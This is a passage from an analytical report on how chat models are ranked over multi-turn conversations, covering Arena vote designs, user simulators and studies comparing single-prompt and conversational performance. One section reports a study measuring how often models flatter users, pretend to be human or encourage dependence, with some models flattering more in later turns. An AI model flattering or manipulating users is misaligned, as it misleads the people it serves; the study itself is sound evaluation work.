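| When people can skip | No separate skip; they can leave | In the battle, as a vote option | Before either reply appears |

Users have to decide whether to skip before they see the replies, which is a small but useful difference. They can still avoid comparisons when they are busy, but they can't skip one just because the two replies are hard to tell apart.

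The current model often has an advantage over the newcomer because it is continuing its own conversation. Scale AI therefore adds an in-flow term to its Bradley–Terry formula. It can estimate this term because the same model is sometimes the current one and sometimes the newcomer. The report doesn't give the size of the effect, so it isn't clear whether users on average prefer the model they have been using or the new one.

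As with Arena's company term, the estimate could combine several causes. The user may have chosen the current model because they like it, may have grown used to its tone, or may be comparing because its last few answers were disappointing. A single in-flow term averages these effects. If one model's earlier replies help its next reply unusually well, the correction removes only the average advantage, and the rest stays in that model's score.

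SEAL Showdown comes closer than Arena's later votes to testing a model on a conversation it has led. But the newcomer benefits from the current model's earlier work. In the appointments example, suppose the current model asked early on whether the day or the month comes first. The user's answer is in the history when the two models are compared, so a newcomer that would never have asked can still produce a correct schedule. The user sees two good schedules and has no reason to credit the model that asked.

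### Continuing a conversation and leading one

Mid-conversation votes and the model-switching experiment together are good evidence that inherited replies can affect which model does better. The experiment shows a direct effect on performance, and Arena's same-company bias shows that voters' choices are related to who wrote the earlier replies. It is still unknown how large the effect on Arena's votes is, or how much of it comes from voters' existing tastes.

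Research on conversation histories can easily blur the difference between replies a model wrote itself and replies that came from elsewhere. The difference matters because a model may repeat its own bad advice even if it ignores someone else's. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares responses written with and without the earlier assistant replies. Its main test takes those replies from recorded conversations, and only an additional test gives each model the replies it wrote itself.

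Xue and colleagues separate the two kinds of evidence in MultiTurnRoute Arena, their platform for testing programs that choose a model for each message. In one track, nine models answered every recorded turn in 3,996 conversations, each time with the original history. Another track uses live conversations, where later messages can depend on the replies. Votes cast mid-conversation in Chatbot Arena come from live users, but they compare two models much as the recorded track does, because both models start from a conversation that has already taken shape.

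The 2025 interface also doesn't credit or penalize a model for how its reply affects later turns. If a model's reply contains a good question and wins the vote, the person's answer goes to the next pair of models, which can use it, and one of them wins the next vote. The first model gets credit only for how good the question looked before the person answered it. Likewise, a model whose reply leads to a dead end is replaced before the consequences appear, and the next pair has to deal with them.

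Battles that last several turns before the first vote are the only ones in which each model continues from its own replies throughout. They make up roughly an eighth of the 2025 votes. People chose to prolong these battles, and both models received the same follow-up messages. None of the three kinds of vote compares two whole conversations in which the same person responded to each model separately from start to finish.

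## Do good single answers predict good long conversations?

Arena mainly measures first answers. This would matter little if the model with the better first answer nearly always did better in a long conversation too. Several research groups have tested parts of this idea outside Arena, usually by giving models similar tasks in a single prompt and in a longer conversation.

Most models do worse in conversation, but a general decline does no harm to a ranking. If every model scored 20 points lower, the order would stay the same. Trouble starts when some models decline more than others. Let $s$ be a model's score on single prompts and $d$ the amount it loses in conversation. The gap between models A and B in conversation is then

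$$(s_A - d_A) - (s_B - d_B) = (s_A - s_B) - (d_A - d_B).$$

A falls behind B only if its loss exceeds B's by more than its original lead. Almost no difference in losses would erase a 30-point lead, but a small one could erase a one-point lead. Arena's leading models are so close that small differences in how well they handle conversation could change their order.

### The same question at the end of a conversation

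In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) compared replies to the same question with and without a conversation before it. They took prompts from AlpacaEval and put up to seven related exchanges in front of each one. In one example, the user first asks about famous game-winning plays in sport, then asks for a commentator's description of the last seconds of a championship game. The final request makes sense by itself, so a model can use the earlier exchanges but doesn't need them. The added user messages are synthetic, and an older model, GPT-4, wrote the replies to them, so every tested model starts from the same history.

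GPT-4.1 judges two comparisons. The first compares the tested model's final reply with GPT-4's reply to the prompt alone. AlpacaEval uses the same GPT-4 reply as its opponent, so the difference between the two win rates measures how much the conversation hurt the model's performance. The second compares the model's final reply with its own reply to the prompt alone, so a 50% win rate means the conversation made no difference.

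| Model | Win rate against GPT-4, single prompt | Win rate against GPT-4, after a conversation | Win rate against its own single-prompt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6% | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0% | 68.2% | 41.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 52.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | 53.2% |
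| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2% | 36.8% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7% | 26.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 40.2% |

Nine of the ten models did worse in long conversations than in single-prompt replies. Against GPT-4, Olmo 3.1 32B lost the most, 7.7 points, followed by Olmo 3 7B with 5.4 and GPT-5 Chat with 5.0. But the ranking barely changed. GPT-4.1 passed GPT-5.2, and GPT-5 Nano passed Qwen 3 32B. The models in each pair were less than two points apart in both settings, and each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain both swaps.

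The last column compares each model with its own single-prompt reply, so it doesn't rank the models against each other, but it shows losses that the comparison with GPT-4 can miss. GPT-4.1 loses to that reply 58% of the time, yet its win rate against GPT-4 falls by only about a point, because a somewhat worse reply can still beat an old model's. Only the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for length, so part of the discrepancy may also come from models writing shorter replies later in a conversation.

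The stable order is reassuring for anyone relying on a single-turn ranking, but the test conditions were narrow. The models did not write their own earlier replies, and no user reacted to what they wrote, so they could not steer the conversation. Graf and colleagues did check whether the quality of the history mattered, and six versions of Olmo 3 7B kept their order when the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote it instead.

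Their training experiments, however, show that conversational ability can change while single-prompt scores stay almost the same. Training an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised its win rate after a conversation from 10.0% to 24.1%, but its win rate on single prompts rose only from 23.9% to 25.1%.

Two other versions of the model rank in opposite orders on single prompts and after a conversation. One was trained on synthetic conversations cut to their first turn, and the other on twice as many full-length ones. The first does better on single prompts, by 50.1% to 44.7%, and the second does better after a conversation, by 43.4% to 38.6%. The researchers made these versions differ on purpose, but the models companies release also differ in how much conversational training they get, though the table suggests that this rarely affects their order so much.

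### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In those tests, the last message contains everything the model needs. People often leave out details and add them later, which is much harder for models to handle. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took about 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces.

One is a school arithmetic problem that asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and later messages supply the hourly rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours.

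GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the pieces, reveals at most one per turn and chooses the one that best fits the conversation, such as one the model has asked about. A program marks every attempted answer, and the best attempt counts. The conversation ends when the model gets the answer right or the user has nothing left to reveal.

Fifteen models each worked through every instruction ten times in each format. On average, they scored 39% lower with the pieces than with the whole instruction. Models kept about 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces in one message, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

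To find out what had declined, Laban and colleagues compared each model's good and bad runs on the same instruction. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71 and its 10th from 70 to 20, so it could still do most of the tasks but failed far more often.

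They found that models tend to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. Repeating the information at the end helps only partly. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it got the pieces one at a time. It scored 76.6 when a last message told it that its answers had been wrong and repeated all the pieces, and 90.9 when it got all the pieces at the start.

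Laban and colleagues report each model's score on each kind of task, so the models' rankings in the two formats can also be compared. Thirteen models completed all six kinds, and averaging their scores gives almost the same ranking in both formats. Of the 78 pairs of models, 7 switch order, and no model moves by more than two positions. GPT-4.1 takes first place from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drops to third. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.95.

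The averages hide a much larger change on one kind of task, in which the model writes commands for other software, such as an instruction to play songs by two artists for set lengths of time. These are some of the 15 models' results:

| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 72.0 | 1st to 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 36.3 | 3rd to 12th |
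| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 33.3 | 6th to 14th |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.5 | 55.9 | 12th to 7th |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 45.5 | 13th to 10th |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older model, goes from 12 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet to almost 23 ahead. With about a hundred instructions and ten runs of each, chance can't plausibly explain a change that large. The overall ranking holds up well, but someone who used the single-prompt scores to choose a model for this kind of work would have chosen badly.

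The simulated user makes this a poor test of steering. It keeps revealing pieces whether or not the model asks for them, so a model that asks good questions ends up with the same information as one that guesses. In the appointments example, the person would mention the date format sooner or later in both conversations. Laban and colleagues expect real users to cause larger losses, since people change their minds, give up or never supply a missing detail, but they can't say which models that would hurt most. Their tasks are also all in English and have checkable answers, unlike many conversations on Arena.

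All fifteen models are now old. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. These figures don't show whether the newer models ranked in the same order in long conversations as they did on single answers.

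The remaining loss doesn't seem to be a fixed property of language models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to split instructions as they would to complete ones, after which the models reached 92–100% of their single-prompt performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also reduced the loss considerably. They argue that models can still do the task but misinterpret what the user wants. If some developers fix this before others, their models will improve in conversation but not necessarily on single prompts.

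### Where the order changes more

Rankings of social conduct change more than rankings of ability. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often models flatter users, pretend to be human or encourage dependence, using real messages from WildChat and rewritten versions of them. They included models released as late as September 2026. For later turns, they gave each model the recorded conversation up to a user's message and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the reply.

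The rank correlation between performance on opening turns and later turns was 0.73 across 15 models. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra took the first two places in both. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from fifth and sixth to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in later turns than in opening ones.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a Chinese test of safety for adolescents, found a correlation of 0.73 between its single-turn and multi-turn parts. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

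Both studies use different conversations for the two rankings, so the changes may partly reflect different topics. Huang and colleagues also chose the longer conversations because ChatGPT had behaved well in its first reply and badly later. Graf's and Laban's teams kept the task the same, and their rankings changed much less overall. The correlation of 0.73 therefore probably overstates how much conversation length alone changes the rankings.

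Agents that score almost equally on a first request can differ more after follow-ups. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test in which models use software tools during a dialogue, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4 all scored between 73.5% and 74.7% on the opening request. By the second follow-up, Opus had lost 6.1 points and the other two had lost more, so Opus stayed in first place and its lead grew. Some of the losses may come from the scoring, because the judge can't see the results of tools that an agent used for earlier requests. An agent that correctly reuses such a result may appear to have invented it.

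*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranks models by how well they play games through dialogue and compares the result with Arena's ranking. For five leading models in English, eight of the ten pairs were in the same order on both. Much of the disagreement came from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which was third in the games but 91st on Arena. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and playing a game by its rules is a different skill from writing answers that people like. The result does show that a model can be reliable over many turns without being popular in open-ended chat.

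### Judging a question by what it leads to

A model gains little in any of these experiments by asking the right question. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people undervalue clarifying questions when they see only one turn. They proposed that raters answer the question and see the model's next reply before stating a preference.

In the experiments, simulated users did the rating. Each ambiguous query had a list of answers that different people might expect, with one simulated user for each answer. These users replied to the clarifying question, which scored higher the more of them then got the answer they wanted. A direct answer won any tie, to discourage needless questions.

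To compare this with ordinary ratings, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of candidate questions. In one version, a program trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences chose the better question in each pair. In the other, the outcomes decided. They then scored the final answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the expected answers and penalises wrong ones. Rating by outcome produced higher scores for all three models:

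| Model | Questions rated on their own | Questions rated by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Both versions used the same candidate questions, so judging by outcome must have reversed some preferences, but the researchers didn't count how many. The table also doesn't compare questions with direct answers, which is the choice an Arena voter may face. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama 2 on outcomes to choose between asking and answering. It then asked a question for 56% of queries, up from 12%, and its F1 score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. Judged by outcome, asking was often better, but no people took part, so we don't know how many would have preferred the direct answer at first.

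Real users are less cooperative than simulated ones, and a good clarifying question doesn't help a model if the user ignores it. In a small study of health advice, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), six participants preferred a chatbot that asked for more context, three preferred one that didn't, and one had no preference. Only one of the ten directly answered the first chatbot's questions. The others more often asked a related question of their own.

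People can also overvalue clarifying questions once they have answered them. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who were asked these questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but spent less time checking the response. They were also more likely to leave a mistake uncorrected if it concerned something the model had asked about. So a vote at the end of a conversation may reward a model for asking a question even if it then ignored the user's answer.

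These studies make it plausible that Arena underrates models that ask useful questions, but none ranks the same set of chatbots by both single answers and long conversations. A direct test would have people choose between a question and an answer, let both conversations continue separately, and then have the same people choose again. It would also need to check the final results, because people could be satisfied with poor ones.

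### What people achieve with a model

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had paid participants answer multiple-choice MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning by chatting with an unnamed model, then checked their answers. Each participant got either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, chosen at random. Since nobody talked to both, only one model's replies could influence what a person wrote next. The researchers also gave both models all 396 questions directly.

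Without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 when participants first tried each question themselves. The ranking stayed the same, but this is only one pair of models, and their order was unlikely to change because the initial gap was so large.

The gap narrowed because people often left out details that GPT-4o needed and caught some of Llama's mistakes. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a participant gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had stated the right answer in only 36% of them. Accuracy with users was lower than GPT-4o's solo accuracy on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. For Llama, it was lower on 39% and higher on 44%.

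Solo accuracy also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if talking to a user made no difference. This is stronger evidence against exam-style tests than against Arena. Arena's users write their own first messages, so its votes already reflect vague wording and missing details, but not how well a model helps someone recover from them.

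Letting each model hold its own conversations can also produce a misleading ranking. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which people ask two models for help with a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the old model's drafts are mostly generic, while the new model's are mostly excellent, which encourages people to bring the new model a harder request next. Harder requests succeed 30% of the time with the old model and 70% with the new.

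Of every 90 people who continue, 10 bring the old model a difficult request and 80 bring one to the new model. The second-turn success rates are then

$$\text{old: } \frac{80(0.9) + 10(0.3)}{90} = 83.3\%, \qquad \text{new: } \frac{10(0.9) + 80(0.7)}{90} = 72.2\%.$$

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of task, yet it appears 11 points worse because people trust it with harder tasks. In Li's analysis, the new model would have led by 4.4 points if both models had received the old model's mix of requests. The harder requests lowered its score by 15.6 points, which leaves it 11.1 behind after rounding.

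The two methods must rank the models in the same order if the gap on identical requests is larger than the effect of the change in requests. Li suggests that companies estimate both before deciding whether they need a live experiment. A large gap, like the one between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, makes agreement likely. The gaps among Arena's leading models are so small that a slight change in what people ask could reverse the order.

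## How else can people compare whole conversations?

In a long Arena battle, one person sends the same messages to two models, so the messages don't fully follow either model's replies. The table describes six other ways researchers have compared conversations, with a battle of several turns in the first row.

| Design | Who determines the next message | Whose replies are in the history | What the judge looks at | What is the same for both models |
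|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena battle | The person, after reading both models' replies | Each model's own | Two conversations, or only the last two replies | The person and every user message |
| Choosing a reply on each turn | The person, after choosing a reply | The chosen replies, from either model | Two possible next replies | The person, the messages and the history |
| Comparing finished dialogues | People who each talk to one model | Each model's own | Two whole conversations | The judge |
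| Rating one model at a time | A person talking to one model | The model's own | One conversation | The rating scale |
| Two separate conversations | One person, talking to each model in turn | Each model's own | Two whole conversations | The person and the task |
| One random model per person | A person talking to one model | The model's own | One conversation or its result | The mix of people and tasks, on average |
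| Simulated user | A language model reacting to each reply | The model's own | One conversation or its result | The task and the simulator |

Some of these designs overlap. For example, a study can randomly assign each person to a model and then record their opinion with a rating.

### Three methods tested on the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues tried the first three alternatives on the same models. Their chatbots are now very old, but the study is still the most direct comparison of the methods. They took BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and compared it with three close relatives:

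- **Reply length:** the same model without its rule that every reply must have at least 20 tokens.
- **Size:** a version with 90 million parameters.
- **Dialogue training:** a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit posts but had no further training on conversations.

Paid workers in the United States played a character described in two sentences. Every conversation opened with "Hi!", and each side spoke six times.

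In the first method, the worker saw two replies on every turn, one from each model, and chose the better one, which the conversation then continued from. In the second, workers read two finished conversations, each between a person and one of the models, and chose the better speaker. In the third, a worker talked to one model, marked each reply and gave an overall rating from 1 to 5 at the end. Workers judged which model they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting.

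For each pair of models and each question, Smith and colleagues collected on average 231 choices between replies, from about 39 conversations, and 324 choices between finished dialogues. For the ratings, they collected about 68 conversations per model. They turned the ratings into win rates by repeatedly drawing ratings for two models and counting how often BlenderBot's was higher. The table gives BlenderBot's lowest and highest win rates across the three questions.

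| How the other model differed | Choosing a reply on each turn | Comparing finished dialogues | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74–84% | 77–85% | 58–65% |
| Smaller size | 49–55% | 56–61% | 60–66% |
| No dialogue training | 85–93% | 54–70% | 70–73% |

No method was best for all three pairs. The Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context, and Smith and colleagues think this was obvious to someone taking part in the conversation but easier to miss in a transcript. The difference in reply length stood out when workers saw both models' replies side by side. The difference in model size was small with every method, and the final ratings showed it best.

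A higher win rate counts as a success here because the researchers expected BlenderBot to be the better model. That expectation is reasonable when the models differ in size or training, but less clearly so when they differ in reply length. Someone who uses only one chatbot never sees a longer reply next to a shorter one, so a side-by-side test may exaggerate how much length matters to them.

The win rates from choosing replies also depend on how the researchers counted. They left out the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the model that won more turns, which pushes win rates away from 50%. If every turn after the first counts equally, BlenderBot beats the Reddit model 75–84% of the time, still the best result for that pair. But its win rate over the version with shorter replies falls to 67–70%, well below the result from finished dialogues.

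Choosing a reply on each turn also shows when a difference between the models appears. When asked which model they would prefer for a long conversation, workers chose the large model's first reply over the small model's only 26% of the time, but its second reply 56% of the time, so a test that stopped after one reply would have ranked the small model first. The small model more often began with "Hi" or "Hello", which may explain why workers preferred its first replies.

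### What these methods cost

Workers spent about 17 hours choosing replies, or 18 hours comparing finished dialogues, to answer all three questions about one pair of models. Rating two models took about 9 hours, because one conversation covered all three questions. But ratings varied so much from day to day that Smith and colleagues had to test all four models at the same time. The final rating also reflected later replies more than early ones, possibly because workers remembered the later ones better. A vote at the end of a long Arena battle could have the same bias.

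When people choose a reply on each turn, both models receive the same history, so a difference in history can't explain why one reply is better. But the history soon contains replies from both models, so one model can benefit from questions the other asked, as in SEAL Showdown.

Finished dialogues avoid this because each conversation has only one model in it. Researchers can also reuse them to compare a new model's conversations with old ones. The main drawbacks are that judging takes a lot of reading and that the judge didn't take part in the conversations. In this study, a judge read 24 short messages for each choice, and today's chatbots often write far more. The two conversations also came from different people, one of whom may have been a better partner.

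Smith and colleagues also tried having each model talk to itself. This method needs no human partner and gave fairly similar win rates, but it can't measure how well a model draws information out of a person.

### One person, two separate conversations

A person can instead hold a full conversation with one model and then another on the same task, so each model receives messages written in response to its own replies.

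*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* used this design to compare AI tutors. Google's LearnLM Team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a learning goal, a character for the student, an opening message and a plan for the conversation. A group of 189 educators played the students. In each comparison, an educator talked to one anonymous model and then another, and said which conversation served the learning goal better. They held 2,666 conversations, or 1,333 pairs.

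In a second stage, 206 educators and other experts read the finished pairs, and about three people judged each one. This design combines separate conversations with comparing finished dialogues. The people who had played the students ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal first, but the experts put Gemini first and preferred its tutoring in 61% of decisive comparisons with ChatGPT-4o. One educator said that a lazy student would have loved ChatGPT-4o, but that it was a poor tutor. Students may like being given the answer even when a teacher reading the transcript can see that they did none of the work.

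Google designed the test, wrote the scenarios and made the winning model. The judges didn't know which model was which, but the scenarios or marking criteria could still have happened to suit Google's model. The result is better evidence that the method works in practice than that Gemini was the best tutor.

### Does the first conversation affect the second?

The main weakness of two separate conversations is carry-over. After talking to model A, the person may understand the subject better, have practised explaining the task or have higher expectations. One of Google's participants realised only after talking to Gemini how intimidating OpenAI's o3 had been.

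Random order helps, but it removes the effect completely only if both models leave the same amount of carry-over. Suppose that model A would score $\delta$ points more than B if each person met only one of them. A conversation with A raises the score of whatever follows by $k_A$, and a conversation with B raises it by $k_B$. When A comes first, its measured lead is $\delta - k_A$. When B comes first, A's lead is $\delta + k_B$. If half the people start with each model, the average is

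$$\frac{(\delta - k_A) + (\delta + k_B)}{2} = \delta + \frac{k_B - k_A}{2}.$$

If $k_A$ and $k_B$ are equal, the carry-over cancels. But the better tutor probably teaches more, which makes the next tutor's job easier. If A's true lead is 10 points, $k_A$ is 6 and $k_B$ is 2, the measured lead is 8. Carry-over can also be negative. If an excellent first tutor makes the second seem worse by comparison, the measured lead may be too large.

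Google's educators already knew their subjects, so they probably learned less from the first tutor than real students would have. Participants' comments show that Gemini came first in some pairs and second in others, but the methods section doesn't mention randomising the order. Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing only the first conversations, but this discards half the data, and different people then judge the two models.

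### The argument for keeping the messages identical

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, considered having participants talk to each model separately but decided against it. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the company's project, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. Participants chose their own topics, and one text box sent every message to both models being compared, as on Arena. Each conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six.

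Their reason was that separate conversations can drift apart until nobody can compare them fairly. In their example, one model gives a brief fact and the other a long tutorial, so the person asks each different follow-up questions. They think those different questions confuse the final judgement, while Google's team regarded the same thing as part of what a tutor should be able to do.

Identical messages work well for comparing replies, but separate messages are better for comparing how well each model helps a person reach a goal. A shared scenario keeps the separate conversations from drifting too far apart. Google fixed the goal and the opening message but let educators react to each tutor, which would have been harder if participants had chosen their own topics.

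For one of HUMAINE's questions, participants judged which model adapted better to them and managed the flow of the conversation more smoothly. The study's approach limits what this question can measure, because participants wrote each follow-up after reading both models' replies. A model could therefore be adapting to a message that its competitor had prompted.

HUMAINE also shows how much it costs to replace volunteers with a planned sample. A typical comparison took 15 minutes, which at £9 an hour comes to about £2.25 before other expenses. In return, Prolific could balance its sample by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Balancing mattered most for age, since a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average.

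### One random model per person

Random assignment removes carry-over if each person talks to only one model. It also comes closest to ordinary use, because people don't see a second answer or have to compare transcripts. Researchers can measure what people achieve, as Chang and colleagues did when they checked participants' answers to exam questions. Arena now uses random assignment to rank agents.

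This design needs more people because differences between them no longer cancel out. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, it needs five times as many.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) provide a good measure of those differences. They paid 107 people to work with nine models on mathematics problems or documents such as emails and blog posts. For each conversation, they assigned a model at random, and the person rated it from 1 to 10 afterwards. They collected 909 conversations, so most people used several models, and earlier conversations could have affected later ones.

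Sometimes two people chose the same problem or topic and happened to get the same model. Their ratings often differed:

| | Mathematics | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 34 | 186 |
| Gave different ratings to the conversation | 85.3% | 78.5% |
| Differed by more than one point | 55.9% | 41.9% |

In 35.3% of the mathematics pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. A single conversation is therefore weak evidence of how good a model is, even when the task is fixed. Dou and colleagues rescaled ratings by each person's average and spread to reduce the effect of strict and generous raters. This is possible only when someone rates several models.

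### Two agents with one instruction

Agents allow another kind of comparison because they can do a lot of work after a single message. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two anonymous agents the same instruction on separate, identical virtual computers. The user first chooses an operating system and sets up the desktop, for example by uploading a file or opening a website. The agents then work at the same time, clicking and typing, and the user watches recordings of both and votes.

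Both agents start with the same request, files and software, which extends the sound control of Arena's first turn to a long task. After that, each agent's own actions determine what it sees, so if one opens the wrong menu, only that agent has to recover. The user also marks whether each agent completed the task correctly, so the vote isn't the only evidence of success.

Wang and colleagues kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 users, covering 12 agents. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second, and users marked about 52% of each agent's runs correct. Correctness was the best predictor of which agent people preferred. When both agents succeeded, people did not consistently prefer the one that took fewer steps or less time.

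But people also judged how an agent worked. Some preferred an agent that failed but had made a sensible attempt to correct its mistakes. OpenAI's Operator ranked above another agent, CoAct-1, although users marked 37.4% of Operator's runs correct, against 41.8% of CoAct-1's. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so the order of these two is uncertain. In a check on 100 recordings, three people judging independently agreed moderately well about which agent was better, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

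The agents could stop and ask the user a question. Those that asked once or twice won more often than those that asked nothing or asked many times. This suggests that people value a useful question when they can see what the agent does with the answer, but it could also be that better agents are better at deciding when to ask.

The design takes a lot of computing and time, since every vote requires running two virtual computers and watching both recordings. Users can answer an agent's questions, but the test doesn't cover the corrections and new requests that make up much of working with an agent. An agent that works well from one instruction may still respond badly to a later one, such as "leave the database alone."

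### Replacing the person with a simulator

A user simulator can respond separately to each model. Unlike a person, it doesn't get tired, learn the subject from the first conversation or need to be paid by the hour. Researchers can also give it the same task and character every time, but it may not behave like a real user.

Xue and colleagues built MultiTurnRoute, a platform for testing routers. Comparing its fixed-history and interactive tracks shows what a simulator adds, and the same contrast applies when comparing single models. In the fixed-history track, nine models produce 45 replies for a five-turn conversation, and the program can then look up a score for any choice a router makes.

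That works only because the chosen reply never enters the history. If it did, there would be $9^5 = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of models over five turns, far too many to prepare in advance. The interactive track runs only the sequence that a router chooses. A simulated user reads each reply and writes another message or ends the conversation. If a model asks for clarification, the simulated user can answer, whereas in the fixed-history track the next recorded message stays the same.

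As a compromise, Xue and colleagues added the selected model's reply to the history in their main experiments but took the next user message from the recording. This tests a model on its own earlier replies and is easy to repeat, but the recorded message may answer a question that wasn't in the model's reply.

The interactive track is a better test of steering, but a judge rates each reply and the platform averages the ratings. If the judge gives a clarifying question a low mark, a better answer on the next turn may not fully make up for it. Xue and colleagues give no results from the interactive track, so it isn't yet known whether the two tracks would rank routers differently.

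### How closely do simulators match people?

Dou and colleagues used their 909 human conversations to test user simulators. A basic simulator using GPT-4o wrote far too much. In mathematics tutoring, its messages averaged about 88 words, compared with 16 for real users. The researchers then gave it a profile based on a real person's conversation. For mathematics, the best profile described how the person interacted, such as their message length and how they asked for help. For documents, the best profile also covered the person's background and preferences.

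They divided the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of model and difficulty level or document type, and compared average ratings from simulated and human conversations. A language model rated the simulated conversations. With profiles, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. That is good agreement, but some of it may come from the same kinds of task being difficult in both simulated and human conversations. It doesn't guarantee that simulated conversations will put two closely matched models in the right order.

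The best simulators also gave many models nearly the same rating. When Dou and colleagues used them to test 18 models on document writing, 17 received between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for conversation quality. Such close ratings are of little use for choosing among good models. Scores for the finished documents varied more, from 7.50 to 8.96, so they were more useful for comparing the models.

A human conversation cost more than fifty times as much as one with a profile-based simulator. The simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while the human one cost $5.33 in mathematics and $6.50 in document writing.

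Results from customer service are less encouraging. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. All of them dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier than people did.

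Their messages help explain why. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people, and almost never wrote the very short messages that made up 29% of human turns. Simulators tended to supply names, order numbers and other details at once, while real customers left things out and complained when the agent made mistakes.

As in the test by Laban and colleagues, an agent that asks the right questions loses its advantage if the simulator gives all the information unprompted. The main experiment by Zhou and colleagues used only one agent, so it doesn't show how often simulators change which of two agents ranks higher.

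Making simulators more human takes more than telling them to be brief or difficult. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a new prompt for GPT-5 mini. Some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Models trained specifically to imitate users did no better. One sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the user.

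The way researchers measure success can also cause errors. The benchmark's program checks whether the agent has left the customer database in the expected state. Among conversations that failed this check, people rated 70.6% as successful, and among those that passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. A realistic simulator wouldn't fix these errors, because the same program would still score the result.

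A simulator can be tested by how useful it is for training assistants, as well as by how closely it resembles people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants with different simulators and then has real people compare the assistants. It argues for basing simulators on real human behaviour instead of asking a model to play a role. This test is practical for developers, but a simulator that is useful for training may still predict poorly which finished model people will prefer.

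Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Researchers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. If the ranking changes, they should base any claim about real users on the human results.

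## How does Agent Arena rank models on long tasks?

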